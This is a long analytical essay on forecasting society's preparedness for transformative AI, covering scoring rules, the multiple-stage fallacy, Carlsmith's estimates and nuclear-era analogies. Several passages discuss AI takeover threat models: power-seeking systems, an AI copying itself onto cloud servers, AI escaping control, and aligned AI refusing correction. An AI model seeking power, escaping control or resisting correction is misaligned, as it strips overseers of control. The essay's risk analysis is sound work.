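# Forecasting whether society will be prepared for transformative AI, and how confident such forecasts can be

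## What is being forecast, and how a probability can be judged

Forecasting society's preparedness for transformative AI means estimating how likely it is that governments, companies and other institutions will have what they need to avoid catastrophe by the time AI is powerful enough to transform the world. People who work on AI risk have debated the question since at least 2013, mainly because the answer affects where people should direct their money and careers. If institutions will probably be ready anyway, extra work on readiness does less good. But a high chance of failure doesn't by itself mean that extra work would do more good, because the failure may be impossible to prevent. A donor or a minister therefore also needs to know how far extra work could change the odds.

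### Ready for what

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people who met the term pictured something much smaller, so Luke Muehlhauser explained it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than that from the Black Death or the two world wars. Even AI surveillance that permanently strengthened authoritarian governments would fall well short of that level of change, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

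Superintelligence is AI that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom (Nick Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*). AI could transform society without being that capable, so a government might be ready for transformative AI but not for superintelligence. A forecast is hard to use unless it specifies which of the two it covers.

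Preparedness means the powers, knowledge, plans and resources that let institutions prevent, withstand or correct harm from AI. The United Nations definition used in disaster planning, in UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), is slightly narrower. It covers anticipating, responding to and recovering from disasters, through measures such as contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises, backed by legal powers and budgets. For AI, preparedness must also include prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related term, societal resilience, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples include screening synthetic DNA orders to make AI-designed pathogens harder to build, and it describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

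People disagree about how many problems society must prepare for. Many who expect superintelligence think nearly everything depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and a co-author, argues for a much longer list that includes new weapons, seizures of power by whoever controls the AI, and the legal standing of digital minds. Two forecasters can give very different probabilities of adequate preparation simply because one has the longer list in mind.

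In the same paper, MacAskill and his co-author would mostly leave some of the later problems, such as nanotechnology, to a well-behaved superintelligence. This approach fails when a problem arrives before the superintelligence can help. For example, a group could use AI of middling strength to take over a country, and then control whatever AI came next. It also fails when the remedy is slow, since treaties take years to negotiate and an official with the wrong instincts may have years left in office. To convey the pace they have in mind, they imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours.

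### Prepared, or lucky

Society is adequately prepared for transformative AI if enough preparation is in place in time to make catastrophe unlikely without relying on luck. This is a capacity reading of "adequately prepared" because it depends on what institutions are able to do. The alternative is an outcome reading, under which society was adequately prepared if things went well.

Capacity can be partly checked in advance. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest imagining that an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud servers today, then asking who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown. These questions can be answered without knowing how likely the escape is. In a small pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list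 and judged that most of these could not be used in time without advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so a gap in any one of them would make the response fail. The team rightly treats these results as tentative, since its own members did the rating and no capability had more than two ratings.

Having a plan does not guarantee the capacity to respond. Mengesha and colleagues recount that influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government's preparations failed against COVID-19 because they had not allowed for asymptomatic spread. Whether preparation is adequate also depends on how hard the problem is. Muehlhauser uses the term "civilizational competence" for society's ability to solve problems of a given kind and difficulty. A society can be competent at aviation safety but very bad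 at handling a problem that develops faster or is less familiar.

Nuclear weapons offer the clearest example of the problem with the outcome reading. Nobody has detonated one in war since 1945. *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the think tank Chatham House (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), uses a series of close calls to challenge the common belief that this record proves deterrence works. It lists 13 occasions since 1962 when nuclear weapons were nearly used (Taipei Times, 2014). In several of them, one person's decision, often against protocol, prevented a launch. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 13 carried an independent 5% chance of nuclear use. The chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95 to the thirteenth power, or 51%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that deterrence works. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*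 (Pelopidas, 2020) finds a "survivability bias" in scholarship on such catastrophes, which could easily arise because only survivors write history.

People make this mistake even when they are told the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, who rated the same choice more highly when it turned out well. Their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate at 1.78 on average if they were told the operation had succeeded and 0.68 if they were told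 it had failed. Even among the 44 people who said the outcome shouldn't count, the ratings were 1.71 and 0.96. The gap is large, though it comes from a single scenario.

Outcomes are still evidence about capacity. If institutions contained ten AI crises by following their plans, that would be considerable evidence that they were prepared. A single good outcome is weak evidence, and a single disaster doesn't prove negligence, because a well-prepared society can suffer a disaster that had only an 8% chance of happening, just as a well-chosen operation can fail.

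So "society will be unprepared" and "catastrophe will follow" need separate probabilities. The link between them is

P(catastrophe) = P(unprepared) × P(catastrophe if unprepared) + P(prepared) × P(catastrophe if prepared).

Someone might be 95% sure that society will be unprepared, and put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it is unprepared and 1% if it is prepared. Their overall probability of catastrophe would be about 19%. They can be nearly certain of unpreparedness and still think that society will probably avoid catastrophe, perhaps because the danger is milder than many fear or because society gets lucky.

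### Credences and how to grade them

A credence is a person's subjective probability for a claim, between 0 and 1. Some people object to assigning one to an event like the arrival of superintelligence, because it can't be repeated many times to count the outcomes. By contrast, if an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, "40% white" has a plain meaning, because anyone can draw a hundred balls and count.

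The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answers that a forecaster can make many forecasts even when each event happens only once. His example is Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters who forecast many kinds of one-off events, such as whether a president will face impeachment. Of the things they call 17% likely, about 17% happen. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration.

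Alexander also points out that a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. The right credence in heads is 50% for a fair coin and for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and 50% is also right for a process one knows nothing about. To learn how much thought went into a number, one has to ask the forecaster. He grants that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about politics. This concession matters more than he suggests, because a good record of forecasting impeachments supports a forecaster's view of superintelligence only if the skill carries over.

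For credences near 0 or 1, log odds are a better guide than percentages to how much evidence someone needs. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a claim is true and the chance that it is false, and independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Someone who starts at 50% has log odds of zero. A piece of evidence nine times likelier if society is unprepared than if it is prepared adds 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) and raises their credence in unpreparedness to 90%. A second, equally strong and independent piece adds another 2.2 but raises the credence only to 98.8%. Evidence that isn't independent adds less, so two reports that rest on interviews with the same officials are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

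A scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Calibration alone isn't enough for a good score, since a forecaster who gave every question the long-run average would be well calibrated but useless. If f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the Brier score is (1 − f)² and the logarithmic score is −ln f. Lower is better on both. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) doubles the Brier score so that it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, the Brier figures below would be twice as large.

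| Credence | Odds | Log odds | Brier score if the forecast fails | Log score if the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 0.998 | 6.9 |

Under the Brier rule, a failed 99% forecast scores only somewhat worse than a failed 90% forecast (0.98 against 0.81). Under the log rule, it scores twice as badly (4.6 against 2.3). A forecaster who declares something certain and is wrong receives an infinite penalty under the log rule, and Karger and colleagues note that no later success can make up for it. They therefore prefer the log rule for existential risks.

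Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A forecaster whose true credence is 95% but who says 99% to sound firm worsens their expected Brier score by about 3% and their expected log score by about 21%. Over a long run of questions, a forecaster who always says 99% scores better than one who always says 90% only if fewer than about one in 25 of the predictions are wrong under the log rule, or about one in 18 under the Brier rule.

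It takes a long record to show that a forecaster's 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making 20 forecasts without a miss, and it takes 59 forecasts to bring that chance down to about 5%. Requiring a perfect record over 59 forecasts would also fail many forecasters who are right 99% of the time, since they have only a 55% chance of achieving one. Over 300 forecasts, the 99% forecaster would be expected to miss about 3 and the 95% forecaster about 15, which would make them easy to tell apart. Few people have 300 resolved forecasts at that level of confidence on any subject.

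### An event that happens at most once

Transformative AI will arrive once or not at all. Either way, it will add only one outcome to each forecaster's record. One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 99% was more accurate than one of 95%, and it gives little evidence about whether 99% was more accurate than 70%.

A forecast of extinction is harder to judge, because nobody may be left to score it. If one forecaster puts human extinction at 1% and another puts it at 30%, the first gets the better score in every future where someone is around to compare them, even if 30% was better supported by the evidence. Scoring rules are no longer proper under these conditions, and a forecaster who cared only about the score would say zero. A forecast of unpreparedness is easier to judge, because society could be unprepared and still survive. A commission of inquiry could then conclude that society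 had been unprepared, though its members could be biased by knowing the outcome, like the people rating the heart operation.

Questions that matter for policy can take decades to resolve, and the delay can itself make forecasts worse. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock suggesting that forecasters who expect to wait for feedback make bolder, more theory-driven predictions. The main remedy they propose is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers split forecasters with strong records into separate teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The natural recruits are superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. Teams can be scored within days, and on short-run questions such predictions have often been as accurate as direct forecasts of the event. But the method measures agreement rather than accuracy,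 and its proposers accept that two teams can converge on a shared misconception. Nobody yet knows how quickly the link between agreement and accuracy fades over longer horizons.

Another proposal is to look for early questions that will resolve within a few years and bear on the distant one. The answer to a good early question would shift forecasters' average estimate of the final outcome a lot and reduce their disagreement about it. We can also check forecasts for consistency without knowing any outcome. For example, people sometimes give a war within three years a lower probability than a war in one of those years, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. Similarly, a forecaster can't coherently give "unprepared and then catastrophe" a higher probability than "unprepared".

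None of these is a score on the question itself, so a forecaster has to work from indirect evidence. This includes step-by-step arguments, historical cases, audits of preparedness, and how institutions have acted so far. Historical cases yield base rates, which are how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Expert surveys and research on calibration also help. The research is especially useful for dealing with model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or model behind a probability is wrong.

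## Breaking the question into steps

Forecasters can estimate whether society will be ready by listing what would have to happen first and judging each step separately. Muehlhauser tried this in 2013, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He asked whether the world's elites (its top decision-makers) would "navigate the creation of AI just fine" without special efforts by people who worry about AI.

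Muehlhauser sketched an argument for hope and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument has three steps: visible signals will probably come before powerful AI; if they do, leaders will probably take safety measures; and if leaders take those measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine. Muehlhauser didn't endorse this argument, and he noted that Shulman might not endorse the details.

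Each step had some support. Progress in speech recognition, games and similar fields had mostly been smooth, and new ideas had often needed years of tweaking, so powerful AI would be unlikely to arrive without warning. Governments had acted effectively on asteroid risk, and leaders had selfish reasons to avoid a disaster that would kill them too. Leaders could also use crude rules to find good advisers, such as looking for Nobel prize winners, and use early AI systems to help make later ones safe.

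In *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser concluded that elites would "probably not" handle the arrival of AI well, and he objected to every step. He saw a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede AI. He thought elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he expected their safety measures to fall short.

The same post includes other people's opinions. Muehlhauser warned that the sample wasn't representative, so we can learn little from counting the optimists and pessimists, and more from their reasons.

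Some of them disagreed about incentives. The economist James Miller thought leaders could understand the danger and rush anyway. If the United States expects China to develop superhuman AI slowly, it can win by going fast, and if it expects China to go fast, it won't want to be left behind. Miller thought private investors would be reckless too. He compared their choice to betting on a racehorse with poor odds when the small print says the world ends if she loses. A gambler should bet everything on her, because the bet will either pay off or stop mattering. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, drew a hopeful conclusion from the same fact that nobody profits if AI kills everyone. She thought it gives people good reason to solve the problem together. Jonah Sinick, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell, likewise expected even people who don't care about the far future to want to prevent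 a catastrophe. They could all be right, since every country can want a safe outcome while none can secure it by slowing down alone. The outcome then depends largely on whether rivals can make agreements that they trust each other to keep.

Others disagreed about timing. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected some AI system to escape control eventually, even after steady progress and apparent success at controlling earlier systems. He thought elites might try to slow things down at the last minute, but probably too late. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought serious observers would see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead. He also expected society to get practice, because each hard control problem would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes.

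Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, doubted that such practice would come. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, and that developers might pass through that range in a weekend. He also expected society to squander any warning it did get, as he thought it was doing with COVID-19. Joe Carlsmith, the Open Philanthropy researcher whose report Soares was reviewing, found the COVID-19 example fairly compelling. But he thought that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, the result could be research bans and intense international coordination. Soares accepted that such a disaster might change minds, but he didn't expect one to come first. Their disagreement about whether leaders would respond therefore came partly from different expectations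 about what warnings leaders would get.

In MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), Muehlhauser instead divided the question into how hard it is to control self-improving AI and whether society is competent enough to solve a problem that hard. He thought the problem looked very hard, partly because people usually fail dozens or hundreds of times before they get something right, and they might have only a few tries with AI. He was pessimistic about society's competence because countries fail at much easier tasks, such as copying the opt-out rules that raise organ donation rates elsewhere. But he acknowledged that someone in 1950 could have doubted that society was competent enough to avoid all-out nuclear war for 50 years, which it did.

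Organ donation is weak evidence, because a country may neglect it through lack of interest rather than lack of ability. Dividing the question is still useful, because the same safety measures could be enough if AI turns out to be easy to control but far too weak if it turns out to be hard. We therefore can't judge whether institutions' measures will be enough by studying the institutions alone.

### From an argument to a number

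Shulman's steps can be turned into a calculation. Muehlhauser's version ends with a good outcome, so the last step has to change: the measures must be enough to make society adequately prepared. The chance of success along this route is then

P(signals) × P(measures, given signals) × P(measures are enough, given both).

Multiplying illustrative values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 gives 27%. The 0.9 is about the highest value consistent with Muehlhauser's doubt about signals, and the other two numbers are invented. Society might also be prepared without any signals, perhaps because officials had planned for AI as a precaution. A 10% chance of that in the 10% of cases without signals would add one percentage point, for a total of 28%.

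The total is very sensitive to the invented numbers. If the chance that measures are taken is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the chance that they are enough is between 0.3 and 0.7, the total ranges from 12% to 51%. The calculation is more useful for showing which uncertainty matters most. The main route's probability would rise from 27% to only 30% if signals were certain to come, but it would double to 54% if the measures were certain to be enough. That last step is also the hardest to check in advance, because what governments and companies have done since 2013 gives some evidence about signals and measures, but much less about whether the measures will work against AI that doesn't exist yet.

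The number of steps also affects the answer. Suppose someone splits the argument into five: signals appear, leaders believe them, leaders agree on a response, they put it in place in time, and it works. The product is only 17% even if each step gets a 70% chance, which sounds fairly optimistic. Three steps at 70% would give 34%, and ten would give 3%, though nothing about the world has changed. To get 34% from five steps, each would need a probability of about 81%, so anyone who divides an argument more finely should usually give each step a higher probability.

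### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks people routinely fail to make this adjustment. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chances at about 75%.

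Yudkowsky identified three errors behind such estimates. People estimate the probability of each stage from how things look today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

The Trump example is only one case, and a low forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the same idea, makes the narrower criticism that Silver's mistake was probably to think that, after passing four stages, Trump would still have only even odds at each of the others. Even the comparison with market odds in March is a little unfair to Silver, because traders by then knew how Trump had passed the four stages as well as that he had.

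The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It uses six steps to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Soares gave his own numbers for the same steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

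| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and understands strategy | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
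| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Soares suspected that the format had produced much of the original 5%. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step will drift towards 50% for each, which gives about 1.5% over six steps and 12.5% over three. Carlsmith's estimate falls between the two. But Carlsmith had also written a three-step version, which gave about 5% too. This is only weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith had deliberately made the two versions consistent. Soares's own quick estimates fit his suspicion better. They gave 77% for the three-step version and 69% for the six-step one, even though he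 knew about the problem and was trying to avoid it.

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in this way goes too far, as Jeff Kaufman (2016) argued in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had ridiculed Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman pointed out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He also noted that people commonly use the method to estimate how many potential customers will end up buying something, and that it does much better there than a single overall guess. Commenting on a Facebook post by Kaufman, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that top forecasters used the method all the time.

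The method works well in the sales example because a company can count how many of the people who reach each step go on to the next. Its probabilities are therefore already conditional and based on data. Nobody has such counts for the arrival of powerful AI. But a forecast still depends on the steps even if nobody lists them, and Carlsmith warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how much has to happen for its conclusion to be true.

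### Steps that succeed or fail together

Conditional probabilities are hard to judge when the same hidden cause affects many steps. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be generally competent or generally incompetent. If they are competent, each of five steps towards preparedness has a 90% chance of success, and if they aren't, each has a 50% chance. Someone who looks at one step alone will correctly give it a 70% chance. But the chance that all five succeed is 31%, nearly twice the 17% that comes from multiplying five 70% chances together. Once four steps have succeeded, institutions are probably competent, so the chance for the fifth is about 87%.

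Carlsmith accepted that general incompetence could link several of his steps in this way. But he doubted that everything was linked, since how easy AI is to align has little to do with when it arrives or how well society responds. A forecaster therefore has to say what the common cause is and which steps it affects, rather than raise every later probability.

Shared causes also make total failure more likely. In the example, the chance that all five steps fail rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. This matters when the items are backups, any one of which would be enough. For example, five safeguards run by the same weak agency protect much less than five independent ones.

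### Which side needs everything to go right

Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen, so survival gets the remaining probability. Soares showed that survival can be treated this way instead. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. These weren't Soares's own estimates. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. For example, a research community that isn't especially competent might still solve an easy problem.

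*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then sorts the ways humanity could survive by which premise fails. A response in the same journal, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), observes that this reverses the usual order of debate, which assumes that humanity will survive and then looks for ways it might not. Even with the order reversed, the estimated chance of survival still depends on how many routes are counted. If there were four independent routes to survival, each with a 50% chance, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving, and each additional route would raise it further.

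The same choice arises with preparedness. Shulman's steps gave a 28% chance of being prepared, or a 72% chance of being unprepared. But one could also say that society will be unprepared only if governments fail to act, companies fail to restrain themselves, and nobody improvises a good response in time. If each of these is given a 70% chance, the chance of being unprepared is 34%.

The choice between these versions depends on whether the items on the list are all required or can substitute for one another. If company restraint could make up for missing laws, the optimistic version is closer to the truth. But if an emergency response needs both a legal power to order a shutdown and someone who can detect the emergency, having one won't make up for lacking the other. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 government capabilities at once,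 which supports the pessimistic version for those scenarios. That result is tentative, but it is direct evidence about whether the items are all required, unlike the number of steps a writer lists.

Most real cases are mixtures, with several routes that each have several requirements. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) handles this by adding routes together:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it takes over. Doom then follows if the AI is misaligned (p₃), or if it is well aligned but won't accept correction (p₄). If every probability is 50%, the first route gives 12.5% and the second adds 6.25%, so leaving out the second would miss a third of the total.

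### Ready for one danger but not another

Even a perfect calculation for AI takeover would leave out much of what society may need to prepare for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes other dangers, several of which need different preparations.

Concentrated power is the clearest example. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might desert. If reliably obedient AI systems could do the work of these people, he would no longer need their support. Aligning AI systems to obey strictly would therefore protect society against AI takeover but make a human takeover easier. To be ready for both, society would also need to limit whom AI systems obey, for example by training them to refuse to help with a coup, and prevent any one group from controlling all the most capable systems.

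New weapons require physical defences. MacAskill and his co-author suggest defending against an engineered virus by installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new pathogens. An aligned AI might help design these defences, but people still have to pay for them and put them in place before an attack.

Digital minds are AI systems that may have experiences or interests that matter morally, and the gaps in preparing for them are in law and ethics. Nobody knows how to tell which systems have such experiences or interests, or how votes should work for a being that can copy itself. Companies will also have reasons to obscure the answer to the first question. Some customers will want AI companions that act as if they have feelings, while owners may prefer systems trained to deny having any.

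Preparing for one danger can make another worse. Better surveillance could help catch bioterrorists, but it would also help an authoritarian government find dissidents. Giving AI systems legal rights could reduce their reasons to deceive people, or it could give them more power to use in a takeover.

So "society will be prepared" may itself combine many requirements. Suppose society has a 50% chance of being ready for each of four dangers: AI takeover, concentrated power, new weapons and digital minds. If readiness for each is independent, the chance of being ready for all four is about 6%. If readiness for all four depends entirely on the same underlying strength, the chance is 50%. Trade-offs like the one over surveillance could push the chance below 6%. A forecaster who reports a single probability of preparedness should say which dangers it covers, because knowing that a company has a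 good plan for controlling its own AI systems doesn't help much in predicting whether a city has enough masks.

### From unprepared to catastrophe

A forecaster can then put the chance of preparedness into the formula that links it to catastrophe. Suppose society has a 20% chance of being adequately prepared, and that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if it is prepared and 30% if it isn't. Then

P(catastrophe) = 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.244,

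or about 24%. For someone who is 80% sure of unpreparedness to be 80% sure of catastrophe as well, they would have to believe that it follows from unpreparedness 99.5% of the time.

The 30% therefore needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control doesn't prove that catastrophe will follow, because existing safeguards may have enough margin. A gap that has stopped growing may also already be dangerous. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction must also explain why people couldn't stop the harm as it spread and why no group of survivors could adapt. Carlsmith also allowed for people containing the harm. He put the chance of humanity permanently losing power at 40%, even if AI systems had already sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage.

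The formula also gives a first estimate of how much extra preparation would reduce the risk. If it raised the chance of being prepared from 20% to 30%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 24.4% to 21.6%. But this assumes preparation causes the whole difference between the 2% and the 30%. Some of the difference probably comes from how hard the problem is. If AI turns out to be easy to control, modest preparations will be adequate, and an unprepared society will also be more likely to avoid catastrophe. Extra preparation would therefore probably reduce the risk by less than 2.8 percentage points.

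## How institutions handled earlier dangers

Leaders have no track record of handling transformative AI, but they have faced many other dangers that experts warned them about. In 2013 Jonah Sinick studied how policy-makers had handled some of these, and MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises his first results. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

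Sinick and MIRI listed six features of AGI's arrival. The more of them a past case shares, the more it should reveal about how leaders will handle AI:

1. The danger may become serious at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world may have very little experience with it by then.
3. A good outcome may depend on solving a hard problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
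5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick considered climate change a poor analogy for AI. He expected its harm to fall mostly on poor people in poor countries rather than on the officials who set policy, so they had much less reason to act than they would with AI. He put the median loss for the poorest people at about 20% of GDP a year, which is small compared with the harm AI might do. Slow progress on emissions would therefore be weak evidence of how leaders will treat AI.

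Sinick ruled out geomagnetic storms, bursts of solar activity that can damage satellites and power grids, as a comparison for AI because the expected losses are too small. The highest estimate he found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox was deadly enough, since it still killed about 2 million people a year in the mid-1960s, and countries worked together to eradicate it by 1979. But he judged it only somewhat similar to AI, because people had known the disease for millennia and several countries had eliminated it before the global campaign began.

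The financial crisis was the closest parallel to AI. It wasn't a new kind of danger, and preventing it would mainly have required coordination within one country. But it hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully.

This was a quick study. The conclusion about the 2008 financial crisis rests on one book, by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Sinick looked even more briefly at cyberwarfare, the Cuban missile crisis and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For the ozone chemicals, he summarised the first 100 pages of one book. MIRI published early to get suggestions and drew no confident conclusions.

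Sinick may also have dismissed the comparison with climate change too easily. He noted that people who think the risk from AI is large may act to save their own lives, while people who think it's small will leave it to somebody else. If most leaders think the risk is small, their incentives on AI look more like their incentives on climate change.

To forecast preparedness from similar past cases, we need to know when each warning came, who acted on it, how long they took, whether a damaging failure came first, and whether the response was enough.

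### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, about a year before the first atomic test. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces what happened to this and later warnings. In September 1944 two senior US science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about a year after the four-year estimate, and the test still surprised most US intelligence officials and military planners.

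By March 1946, experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written a detailed plan for the US State Department. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would hand over its bombs in stages.

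Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the talks, presented a tougher version that June. Violators would face punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The plan would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal secrets while the United States had given up almost nothing and could still back out. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their atomic weapons first, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and that each country punish violations under its own laws.

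The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls what followed a debate in name only, in which neither side was inclined to move. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to act "without any interference or control from the outside". Stalin's papers complicate this account a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised the Soviet position for lacking one. But in August 1945 he had also started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet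 Union had a veto in the Security Council. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that it would probably have failed anyway. They also warn against relying too much on a single outcome, since one large shock could have changed it, and suggest studying how people made decisions along the way. Encouragingly, a plan that would normally have looked naive became official US policy within a year of Hiroshima, because the bomb was so spectacular and the war had discredited ordinary politics. But by mid-1946 the US and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. A government that endorses a radical plan for controlling AI may therefore have little intention of carrying it out.

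### Close calls and partial treaties

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to the war that the plan's supporters had feared. Sinick thought that even a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war would reflect badly on the leaders involved, since they had strong personal reasons to avoid one. He described this as a guess, but later evidence about a Soviet submarine supports his concern.

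The submarine, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October it had to surface to recharge its batteries while US forces were hunting it. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on, firing their cannons, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started. Other submariners say he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and he called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

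None of the people who describe the order saw the exchange. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke publicly in 1997 he left out the order and his part in stopping it. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that published his account in English, reads that account as implicit confirmation. The commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years, and the Americans didn't know about it at the time, so US leaders couldn't learn from one of the most dangerous moments of the crisis.

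The US military knew about its own false alarms. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how, in November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached the live screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. In June 1980, NORAD's routine messages, which should have reported "000" missiles, began to show a 2 in place of some of the zeros. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD had learned something from the 1979 alarm and kept its fighters on the ground.

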